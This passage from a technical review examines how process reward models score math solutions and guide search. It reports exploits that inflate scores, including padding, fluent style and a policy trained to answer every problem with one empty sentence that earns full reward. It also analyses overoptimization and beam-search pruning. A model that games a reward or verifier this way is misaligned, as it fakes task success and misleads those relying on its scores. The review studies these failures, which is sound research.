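The successful edits mostly gave a wrong answer and then added fluent checking steps that scored above the solution's average. A control experiment suggests that these steps worked by diluting the lower scores in the average, rather than by deceiving the PRM with fake checks. Shihab and Afrin replaced the original edits with mechanical ones, which included padding with no content, wrong arithmetic, swapped numbers and dropped steps. Every edited solution again ended in a wrong number. They found 47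 exploits under the mean, all from padding. Any harmless line with a high score can therefore raise the mean, whether or not it claims to check the answer.

The choice of search algorithm made little difference. With the same number of trials, random edits and a plain run through all 25 categories found exploits in slightly more of those categories.

The minimum rule gave less protection on harder problems. With 82 solutions from MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the researchers found 41 exploits under the mean and 19 under the minimum. Scores rose by at most 0.020 under the minimum, compared with 0.232 under the mean. On an RLHFlow PRM built from Llama 3.1, hundreds of edits raised the score under both rules, but never by more than 0.005. Shihab and Afrin suggest that a sensible threshold would screen out rises this small. That is reasonable when a program accepts or rejects a solution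 by its score. In a search, only the order of the scores counts, so even a rise of 0.005 can change which of two nearly tied candidates ranks higher, though most candidates will be further apart.

They didn't test last-step scoring, where the length of the padding makes no difference and an edit succeeds if its final line scores higher than the original final line. The examples from Snell and colleagues suggest that closing remarks change the score only slightly, up by 0.03 in the coordinate problem and down by 0.02 over the first six closing lines in the daps problem. Both solutions were correct, however. For search, it matters more how a PRM scores a reassuring last line after a wrong answer, and neither set of results shows this.

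### Style, corrupted logic and a one-sentence solution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly which features of a solution affect its score. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed the style but not the reasoning, and the other four broke the link between the question and the reasoning or added a false assumption. They scored the results with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using the lowest step score, and with the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, using the last step's score because that PRM estimates the chance of success. The table gives the average change in score.

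| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step internally | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits barely changed the scores, and wordier steps scored slightly lower, so neither PRM rewards wordiness itself in ordinary solutions. The results for corrupted logic are uneven and hard to interpret, because the paper's text and averages are inconsistent about the swapped question. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes a solution to the wrong question and the Qwen PRM mostly doesn't, but the Qwen PRM's scores fell more on average.

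Tiwari and colleagues' edits don't quite establish their conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. GPT-4o's rephrasings were presumably as fluent as the originals, so a pure fluency detector and a perfect verifier would both have given them the same scores as the originals. The average drops of 0.85 and 0.78 are also hard to explain if the Qwen PRM measures only fluency. The Skywork PRM's weak response to false assumptions may be partly legitimate. In the printed example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution then continues unchanged. If the final answer is still right, a score that predicts success needn't fall much.

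The stronger evidence comes from training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out why scores rose, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training, a share the researchers attribute to style.

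The 43% comes from one PRM and one policy model. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but little of it can reflect good reasoning, because the policy model still gets almost every problem wrong. Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions in the first experiment by about 0.02, and those of the trained model's solutions by 0.169. This suggests that a preference too weak to matter in typical text can become important once training has pushed the text towards it. However, the two figures come from Skywork PRMs of different sizes, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with training.

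In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings worked very well on the smallest PRM but poorly or not at all on the two larger ones.

When a policy model was trained against the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero within 100 training steps, because the model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is expected under the minimum rule, because the sentence contains no mistake and there is no second step whose score could lower the minimum.

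A search would be less vulnerable to this trick, because the sentence gives no answer and so can't win a vote over final answers. It could still take up places in the first round of a beam search, where an opening with no claims scores higher than one with a calculation that might be wrong. This would usually waste one round, since the policy model can start solving the problem in its next step. A forecasting PRM like that of Snell and colleagues should be less likely to favor the empty opening, since the chance of success is about the same after it as before it.

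### Skipped reasoning

A solution can also leave out an argument it needs. Suppose a problem has two cases and the policy model works through only one. Every line it writes may be true. A PRM scores written steps, so it can't score the missing case. It can penalize the gap only by giving a lower score to a later step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

Whether a PRM should flag a gap in the reasoning depends on its labels. Under Monte Carlo labels, an omission lowers the label only if it makes a wrong answer more likely. If the missing case happens not to affect the answer, the completions still succeed and the step after the gap gets a high label, which is accurate as a forecast. A PRM trained on correctness labels should flag the gap, but only if the annotators treated true but unsupported statements as errors.

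Omitting a low-scoring step can also raise a solution's overall score directly. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Without the third step, the minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the product from 0.26 to 0.65, if the other scores stay the same. The final step's score may change, because the PRM scores that step in light of the steps before it. Under last-step scoring, omitting the third step helps only if it raises the final step's score above 0.8.

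A milder version of this occurs in the coordinate problem, where the policy model expands a bracket, collects terms, subtracts 320 from both sides and divides by −40 in a single step. The PRM gives that step one score, 0.12. The step includes all four operations, but they share a score when each could have received a low one of its own. Under the product or minimum rule, combining operations this way has much the same effect as omitting them.

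Direct evidence that PRMs reward missing steps is scarce. Snell and colleagues don't list skipped reasoning as a separate fault, although a one- or two-step solution to a competition problem will often skip some. None of the eight edits that Tiwari and colleagues made removes a reasoning step. When they removed the question, the Qwen PRM's average score fell by only 0.07. It fell far more when they changed the numbers in the question, which made the question contradict the steps. We would expect this pattern if the PRM often overlooks omissions, but the evidence is indirect because the missing text was the question rather than a step.

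The closest test is Shihab and Afrin's control experiment, in which dropping steps produced no exploits. This is weak evidence against a general reward for omission. Each edited solution also ended in a wrong number, so the gain from dropping a step had to outweigh any loss from the wrong ending. The experiment also used the mean of the step scores, but omission should help most under the product or the minimum. A fairer test would delete one necessary step from a correct solution, keep the answer unchanged, and compare the scores under each rule.

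## Why picking the highest of many imperfect scores can favour wrong steps

A padded, bare or incomplete step harms a search only if the policy model writes it and the PRM ranks it above sound steps. A larger pool of candidates makes this more likely. The search keeps the highest-scoring steps, and a step can score highly because it is good or because the PRM greatly overrated it. Whether a larger pool also makes the choice worse depends on which steps the PRM greatly overrates.

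### The best of many noisy scores

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turned this idea into a formula for how wide a beam search should be. In their model, candidate i gets the score

Rᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is its true quality and εᵢ is the PRM's error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the same for every candidate. One of the n candidates is correct. The other n − 1 are wrong, and their quality is lower by the same amount, Δ.

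On average, the correct candidate's score equals its quality. This is also true of each wrong candidate taken alone, but not of whichever wrong candidate scores highest, because the largest of many random errors is usually well above zero. For large n, the best wrong candidate gains about

σ√(2 log(n − 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. If Δ is 2σ and there are 16 candidates, the formula gives the best of the 15 wrong ones a gain of 2.33σ, so on average it outscores the correct one by 0.33σ.

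Dalal and colleagues set this gain equal to Δ and solved for n, which gives a proposed limit on the size of the pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

Search is expected to improve on a single sample when N is below n̂ and to do harm when N is above it. In the paper's version of beam search, each of the k surviving prefixes gets k continuations, so N = k² and M = k. The limit on N therefore also limits the beam width, k.

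| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool, n̂ | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit grows exponentially with the square of Δ/σ, so a modest improvement in the PRM raises it a great deal. For the limit to reach 256, the largest pool that Snell and colleagues used, Δ/σ would need to be about 3.3.

### Why the limit does not mark a loss

The formula compares the average score of the highest-scoring wrong candidate with that of the correct one, but accuracy depends on how often the correct candidate scores highest. In this model, a random pick from the pool is correct with probability 1/n. If all the candidates had equal quality, the correct one would also score highest with probability 1/n, by symmetry. Any advantage in quality can only raise that probability. Picking the highest score is therefore more accurate than picking at random at every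 n, even far above n̂.

In the model, there is also only one correct candidate whatever the pool size, so every added candidate is wrong. With independent sampling, some of the added candidates can be correct. If 10% of the policy model's candidates are correct, a pool of 256 will contain about 26 correct ones. The table compares the two cases for Δ = σ, where the limit is 2.6 and all four pools exceed it.

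| Candidates | Random pick, exactly one correct | Top score, exactly one correct | Top score, each correct with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 34% |
| 64 | 2% | 11% | 48% |
| 256 | 0.4% | 4% | 60% |

In the last column, a random pick would be right 10% of the time at any pool size, while the top-scoring candidate is right more often as the pool grows. When the scores of right and wrong candidates have equal normal noise, a higher score is always stronger evidence of correctness. With Δ = σ, each additional σ of score multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by about 2.7. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so the candidate with that score is more likely to be correct. The top score also overstates that candidate's quality by more as the pool grows, but this doesn't affect a search, which uses only the order of the scores.

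Even when we compare only averages, n̂ is too low, because the approximation behind it is accurate only for very large pools. The best of 15 wrong candidates gains about 1.74σ on average, while the approximation gives 2.33σ. With Δ = 2σ, the best wrong score overtakes the correct one at about 27 wrong candidates, while the formula gives between seven and eight.

Dalal and colleagues also note that beam search discards the correct prefix only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. They conclude that their limit is a lower bound on the safe beam width, and that search may still help beyond it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that search degrades performance beyond the same limit, because a lower bound on the safe range doesn't establish where harm begins.

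### Errors that depend on correctness

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices, used each proxy to pick the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n), and recorded the larger model's "gold" score for each response picked.

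As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. They described the curve by

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and d measures how far selection has moved the responses away from what the policy model normally writes. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0.8 at n = 4, 2.1 at n = 256 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it in a new experiment that went up to 60,000.

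They also calculated what would happen if the proxy score were simply the gold score plus independent normal noise. The expected gold score would then rise in proportion to the proxy score, at the rate

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If signal and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. More noise makes that fraction smaller but never negative, so this kind of error can't make the true score decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did observe a decline, so they concluded that the noise must break these assumptions or that some other effect must be involved. The same reasoning applies to the model of Dalal and colleagues, which also uses independent normal noise.

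The assumptions fail, for example, when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than the quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields responses that are no better on average than unselected ones, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the same selection raises quality without limit.

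Heavy tails can erase all the benefit of selection, but they don't make the result worse than a single sample if right and wrong candidates have the same error distribution. Best-of-n also moves into the tail slowly as n grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward best-of-n can reach is at most a power of log n, which rules out the most severe form of the problem.

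To fall below single sampling, a search needs errors that are larger or heavier-tailed among wrong candidates. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and their scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong candidates average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The top score belongs to a correct candidate this often:

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
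| Top score correct | 50% | 73% | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The PRM is the same in every column, and on average it scores correct candidates clearly higher than wrong ones. That difference decides the outcome when the pool is small. But the wrong candidates' scores are more spread out, and this decides the outcome in a large pool, where the very highest scores come mostly from the group with more extreme values.

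Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between error and quality also explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw. Kwa's team measured the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 generated texts and found a roughly normal distribution, with no sign of a heavy tail. This evidence is indirect because it concerns scores rather than errors, and because Starling judges whole responses. A PRM whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. For such a PRM, it matters instead whether wrong prefixes are over-represented among the scores closest to 1.

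A verifier's errors do less harm when it only accepts or rejects candidates, because there is no highest score to pick. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a program that returns a randomly chosen accepted candidate. With few samples, the program does almost as well as if the verifier never accepted a wrong candidate. With many, its success rate levels off at the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and more sampling neither raises nor lowers it. If 10% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rest, that share is 67%.

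More sampling can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to estimate that the best number of samples is three or fewer, even when computing is free. This is probably because further samples mostly add accepted answers on problems that the policy model seldom solves, where a larger share of accepted answers are wrong.

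### How much damage rare errors can do

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much best-of-n can lose when a reward model errs on rare responses. They summarize the reward model's quality by ε², its average squared error over the responses that the policy model writes. Compared with a good reference policy, the loss in true reward is at most about

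C/N + √(N × ε²),

leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the reward. N is the number of complete responses, and C is large if the policy model seldom writes the responses that the reference policy prefers. The first part shrinks as N grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second part grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

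The square root arises because a low average error can include rare, large errors. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response in N, which it overrates by δ. Its average squared error, ε², is then δ²/N, so δ = √(N × ε²). A pool of N samples has about a 63% chance of including an overrated response, and if δ is large enough, that response gets the highest score. For the same ε², a larger N allows rarer, larger errors. With ε² = 0.01, δ can be 0.2 at N = 4, 0.4 at N = 16 and 0.8 at N = 64. At N = 100 it reaches 1, the full range of a typical PRM's scores.

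Huang and colleagues also proved that the loss described by the second part can actually occur. For any N above a small constant, they can construct a problem on which best-of-N loses roughly that much. These are worst cases, though. Another reward model with the same ε² might spread its errors evenly over all responses, and selection would then do much less damage. Both models have the same average error, so a PRM's accuracy on ordinary samples is a poor guide to how large a search it can support.

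They measured both accuracy and reward as N increased, whereas Snell and colleagues' budget curves do not show the two together. On GSM8K, with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the reward of the selected responses kept rising. This fits the earlier definition of exploitation, but the reward model was a general one that scored complete responses, and there was no search over steps.

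The result depended heavily on the reward model. With Mistral-7B as the policy model and N = 8,192, choosing the response with the highest OpenAssistant score reduced accuracy by 12% on GSM8K and 20% on MATH, relative to a single sample. With ArmoRM, a larger reward model, accuracy rose by 64% and 102%. Huang and colleagues also plotted the scores of another small policy model's right and wrong responses to one GSM8K problem. Under ArmoRM, the best right response outscored every wrong one, so choosing the highest score from a large enough pool would always give a right answer on that problem.

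More training data should delay the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much true reward can be gained from a reward model trained on M pairwise comparisons. The gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where K is the divergence that Gao, Schulman and Hilton called d², about log n for best-of-n. Once log n passes log M, further selection has nothing more to draw on. Their upper and lower bounds differ somewhat, and together they imply that the largest useful n grows at least as fast as the square root of M and at most in proportion to it. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained on preferences between whole responses, so the rate may be different for PRMs trained on step labels.

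### How beam search copies an overrated step

A made-up example can show what such a rare error does to a beam search. Suppose that the policy model writes a certain wrong first step in 1% of its samples, and that the PRM scores it above every sound first step. The chance that a pool contains the step at least once is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Candidates | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% |

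The PRM might be perfectly accurate on the other 99% of first steps, so a test on ordinary samples would barely reveal the fault. On problems where the policy model behaves this way, a search with four candidates samples the step about one time in 25. With 256 candidates, it samples the step nearly every time.

Best-of-n is just as likely to draw the bad step, since the policy model writes n opening steps under either method. But best-of-256 ends with two or three solutions that contain it, whereas beam search copies the step. Suppose N = 256, M = 4, and the bad step appears once in the first round. Beam search keeps it, and the policy model writes four continuations. If the descendants keep scoring at the top, the next three expansions produce 16, 64 and 256 of them. They can therefore take all 64 surviving places after three expansions and make up the whole pool after four. With M = 16,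 only 16 prefixes survive each cut, so the descendants can take all the surviving places after one expansion and make up the whole pool after two.

The takeover happens only if the descendants keep the top scores. This is plausible if the PRM overrates something that stays in the text, such as an unjustified simplification that makes every later step look easy. It is less plausible if the high score came from the first step's wording, because the next step gets a new score and may lose the advantage. In both cases, the independence that Dalal and colleagues assume is unlikely to hold for continuations of the same prefix, since they share all their text except the last step. Scoring the prefix again wouldn't remove the error because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes, repeated verifier calls on one candidate are not independent.

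Copying also removes the protection that a weighted vote normally gives. Suppose every solution containing the bad step ends in the same wrong answer and scores 0.95. Suppose also that 40% of the other solutions reach the right answer, with an average score of 0.6. The table gives the total weight behind each answer when the pool starts with one bad first step, or with three for best-of-n.

| Method, 256 final solutions | Copies of the bad step | Weight of wrong answer | Weight of right answer |
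|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 3 | 3 | 61 |
| Beam search, M = 4, three-step solutions | 16 | 15 | 58 |
| Beam search, M = 4, four-step solutions | 64 | 61 | 46 |
| Beam search, M = 16, three-step solutions | 256 | 243 | 0 |

In a weighted vote over independent solutions, the correct ones easily outweigh three overrated ones, though plain best-of-n would have returned the wrong answer. After a beam search, the vote fails once enough of the pool descends from the bad step. This requires a solution of at least four steps with M = 4, but only three with M = 16. By then, with M = 16, prefixes containing the bad step have also replaced every prefix that could still have reached the right answer.

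With M = √N, a larger budget makes the search more likely to draw the step and lets its copies take over faster. If this was the version of Snell and colleagues' search that did worse than best-of-n, such copying may be part of the reason.

### Beam search with a PRM and with perplexity

Dalal and colleagues tested their theory on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They scored steps either with the Math-Shepherd PRM or by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. For perplexity, each policy model scored its own solutions, and the search preferred those with the lowest values. The researchers ran every beam width from 1, which is a single sample with no selection, to 4. The table gives accuracy at widths 1 and 4.

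| Policy model | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |

With the PRM, all three policy models did best at the greatest width, gaining 3.4 to 8.9 points. Mistral's accuracy dipped at a width of 3 before recovering, but Dalal and colleagues attributed this to variance and so found no turning point for the PRM. With perplexity, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, while Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral 3.9. These losses are uncertain, since Llama's result at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points. But the standard errors include differences between subjects, so the uncertainty about the change is probably smaller.

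The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of scorer decides whether search helps, but it hardly tests the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity because search didn't help, and a limit of at least 4 for the PRM because it did. Any theory in which a better scorer supports a wider search would fit these results equally well.

If the accuracy losses under perplexity are real, they are evidence against equal noise. A scorer with no information would leave accuracy unchanged, because choosing prefixes at random yields ordinary samples. A search loses accuracy only if its scorer favours wrong steps. Perplexity could well do this, since a language model may assign a higher probability to a common mistake or an empty remark than to a correct but unusual step.

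In high-school biology, Mistral got 63.0% with a single sample and 59.7% with a search using a beam width of 4. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 cases where the single sample was right and the search was wrong, and found that the search's solution consistently had the better perplexity score. This would be consistent with perplexity misleading the search, but a search for better scores will usually find better ones than a single sample, whether its answer is right or wrong. The comparison would be more informative alongside the cases where the search was right and the single sample was wrong.

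They also found that the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, and they recommend checking this margin before widening a search. A small margin may mean that the scorer doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, or that the two candidates have nearly the same content. A large margin doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring step is better, since the overrated step in the example above would win by a large margin.

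The greatest width Dalal and colleagues tested was 4, which corresponds to N = 16 and M = 4. They stopped there because a single subject with one random seed already took about a week on one A100 processor. Snell and colleagues saw beam search lose its lead at much larger budgets, up to N = 256, which would need a width of 16 under the same scheme.

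## How early pruning discards correct solutions

Beam search can do worse than independent sampling even if the verifier never overrates a wrong step. It never restores a discarded prefix, so once it has discarded every prefix that could still lead to the right answer, the remaining rounds produce only wrong solutions. This can happen because the verifier underrates an unusual but sound opening, or because of random error in the scores. Most of the evidence on how often pruning fails this way comes from Yu and colleagues, who traced failed searches back to the cut where they went wrong.

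### Coverage with up to 32 solutions

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K or MATH training problems to use as policy models. They built the verifiers from these models. They trained the OVMs on 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem, and the PRMs on the published Math-Shepherd labels. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the coverage.

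In the paper's notation, b is the number of prefixes that survive each cut (N/M here) and K is the number of candidates (N here). In one series of runs, M stayed at 8 while N grew from 8 to 256, so the search completed between 1 and 32 solutions. The paper compares the search's coverage with that of the same number of independent solutions.

The coverage of guided search grew with the number of solutions, but more slowly than that of independent sampling. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led independent sampling by over 20 points when each method produced one solution, but it had fallen behind by the time each produced 16. On MATH, independent sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 solutions. At 32 solutions, PRM-guided search trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH, while OVM-guided search trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 20 on MATH.

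A second series kept eight prefixes at each pruning step and increased only N. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell, even though the policy model generated many more candidates.

### What the comparison leaves out

The first series compares the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, not equal compute. At 32 solutions, the search therefore loses despite sampling about eight times as much as its competitor. Matching the compute would make that loss larger. It would also shrink the search's early lead, because its single solution would then compete with eight independent ones. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time.

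Coverage also doesn't measure which answer a program returns. For example, on ten problems, independent sampling might produce a right solution to nine, but always as a small minority of its samples, while a search might produce mostly right solutions to six and none to the other four. Independent sampling would have better coverage, nine to six, but a majority vote would get six problems right with the search and none with independent sampling. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that coverage and accuracy are equal where a program can check every solution, as in formal theorem proving.

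Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the Qwen PRM of the same size on 23 sets of problems. Eight independent solutions included a right one for 79.8% of problems on average, but the PRM picked a right one for only 72.7%, leaving about seven points of coverage unused. Beam search with four survivors and 24 candidates per round reached about 72%, not a statistically significant difference. A search could therefore lose several points of coverage without losing accuracy, if it lost them on problems where the PRM would have picked a wrong solution anyway.

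Yu and colleagues found the Math-Shepherd data noisy, with labels missing from some steps, and suspected that this made their PRMs worse than their OVMs. The policy models in the PRM runs were also trained on different solutions from those used in the OVM runs, so the PRM runs' larger deficit on MATH doesn't establish that PRMs guide search less well than OVMs.

### A reversal without a new exploit

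The verifier helps a lot at one solution but does harm at 32. Extreme scores could explain this, since a larger pool contains more badly overrated steps, but that explanation fits the second series better than the first. When M is always 8, the first cut keeps the best-scoring eighth of the candidates at every budget, so the score a first step needs to be kept hardly changes.

A simpler explanation is that the verifier is helpful on most problems and consistently wrong on a few. Suppose that an independent solution succeeds 30% of the time on each of 100 problems. On 80 of them the verifier raises the success rate of each finished solution to 60%. On the other 20 it ranks every sound opening too low, and the search discards them all. Treating the search's finished solutions as independent, which is generous to it, gives this coverage:

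| Finished solutions | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 30% | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| Beam search | 48% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

Search goes from an 18-point lead over independent sampling in the first column to a 20-point deficit in the last, although the verifier is equally good in both. Independent sampling eventually solves all the problems on which the verifier helped, which leaves only those on which the verifier was misleading.

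Finished solutions from a beam search aren't fully independent, which lowers coverage further. The effect is easiest to see with a verifier that scores at random. If N is 256, M is 8, and all 256 first steps differ, the first cut does no harm, because 32 first steps chosen at random are as good as 32 fresh ones. But the policy model then writes eight continuations of each, and the 32 prefixes that survive the second cut descend from only about 21 first steps. After three more cuts, about 11 first steps remain.

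If solutions have five steps, the search ends with 32 solutions that share about 11 openings. Suppose solving a problem depends entirely on a sound first step, which the policy model writes 5% of the time. At least one of 32 independent solutions will have that step in 81% of attempts, compared with about 43% for the search. Random scores have no weakness for a search to exploit, so the whole difference comes from pruning. The program that Yu and colleagues used prioritized non-duplicate steps, but this doesn't stop different steps from sharing an opening.

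### Where failed searches lost the right answer

To find out where searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined OVM-guided runs with 64 candidates and 8 survivors per round. They had the policy model complete each candidate prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the prefix as viable if any completion reached the right answer. Under this definition, a search failed either because the policy model had written no viable prefix in some round or because the search had discarded all the viable ones.

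| Policy model and problems | No viable prefix written | Pruning failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeekMath, MATH | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Mistral, MATH | 22.9% | 77.1% |

The two causes overlap as defined, since a search that discards its last viable prefix will usually have none in the next round. The shares add up to 100%, so each failed search presumably counts once, under whichever failure came first. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for PRMs, because they expected similar results.

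These shares are high partly because the test for viability is generous. In the first round on MATH, 64 candidates with 16 completions each make 1,024 attempts, and one success is enough to show that a viable prefix existed. If independent solutions succeed 0.5% of the time, 1,024 attempts will include a success in up to 99% of cases, while eight independent solutions, the number this search finishes, would include one in only 4%. Many of the recorded pruning failures may therefore come from problems that independent sampling would also have failed at the same size. The table is good evidence that most failed searches fail because of the cuts, but it doesn't measure how much of the deficit against independent sampling the cuts explain.

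The labels also miss some viable prefixes. If a prefix has a 5% chance of success, sixteen completions will all fail 44% of the time, and four will all fail 81% of the time. If the missed prefix was the only viable one in its round, the analysis wrongly attributes the pruning failure to the policy model.

### The first cut

Yu and colleagues also tested the first round of pruning alone, with up to 256 first steps per problem. They counted pruning as successful if it kept at least one viable first step, and compared the OVMs and PRMs with an ideal selector that succeeds whenever the pool contains one. As the pool grew, the ideal selector succeeded on more problems, while the OVMs and PRMs improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse. Keeping more steps narrowed the gap, but it was still substantial when 16 were kept.

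Comparing a verifier with random selection is more useful than measuring its gap from the ideal selector, which no selector without access to the answers could match. If the program keeps eight first steps at random, its chance of keeping a viable one is the same whether it draws them from 16 candidates or 256. So if a verifier's success levels off as the pool grows, the extra candidates aren't helping, and if its success falls, it must be choosing a worse set of steps from the larger pool.

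When pruning keeps only one candidate, a fall in accuracy would be a clear sign of exploitation, for the same reason as in best-of-n. When it keeps several, accuracy could also fall because the survivors are too similar. If eight different first steps each have an independent 30% chance of being viable, at least one is viable 94% of the time. If the eight are rewordings of one step with a 60% chance of being viable, that figure drops to 60%. The average survivor is better in the second case, but pruning more often leaves no viable step.

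Yu and colleagues divided the rounds into four groups by the share of viable candidate prefixes and found that the number of pruning failures rose steadily as that share fell. We would expect this from almost any imperfect selector. The following table shows how often a random choice of 8 prefixes out of 64 would discard every viable one.

| Viable prefixes among 64 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
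| All discarded by chance | 88% | 58% | 9% | 0.2% |

Early pruning also permanently discards candidates when PRM scores are least informative. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between PRM scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They attribute the decline to poor estimates by the PRM, but some decline would occur even with a perfect forecaster, because the outcome is often still undecided ten steps from the end.

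*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how such failures add up. A search that keeps one prefix can fail in two ways. Either none of its N candidates is viable, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ if each is viable with probability p, or a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one. A larger N reduces the first risk but also adds non-viable competitors, which can increase the second. A search that keeps w prefixes discards all the viable ones only if at least w non-viable prefixes outscore them, so a wider beam is safer at each cut. The risks still accumulate over a long solution, and a 5% chance of losing every viable prefix in each round becomes about a 40% chance over ten rounds.

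### When the verifier makes no mistakes

Beam search can discard the best solutions even with an exact verifier. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, using a policy model that writes a string of H symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where H is even. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always earns 2^(1 − H/2). The verifier scores each prefix by the exact average reward over the policy model's possible completions.

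For H = 2 the consolation reward is also 1, so the smallest case with a real difference is H = 4, where it is 0.5:

| First symbol | Rewards of the eight possible strings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 for 0000 and 0100, 0 for the other six | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 for every string | 0.5 |

Suppose the search considers every possible next symbol and keeps two prefixes at each cut. Both first symbols survive, since there are only two. Of the four prefixes in the next round, 00 and 01 score 0.25, while 10 and 11 score 0.5. The search keeps 10 and 11, and after that it can't score more than 0.5. Best-of-16 with the same exact rewards would find a perfect string 88% of the time.

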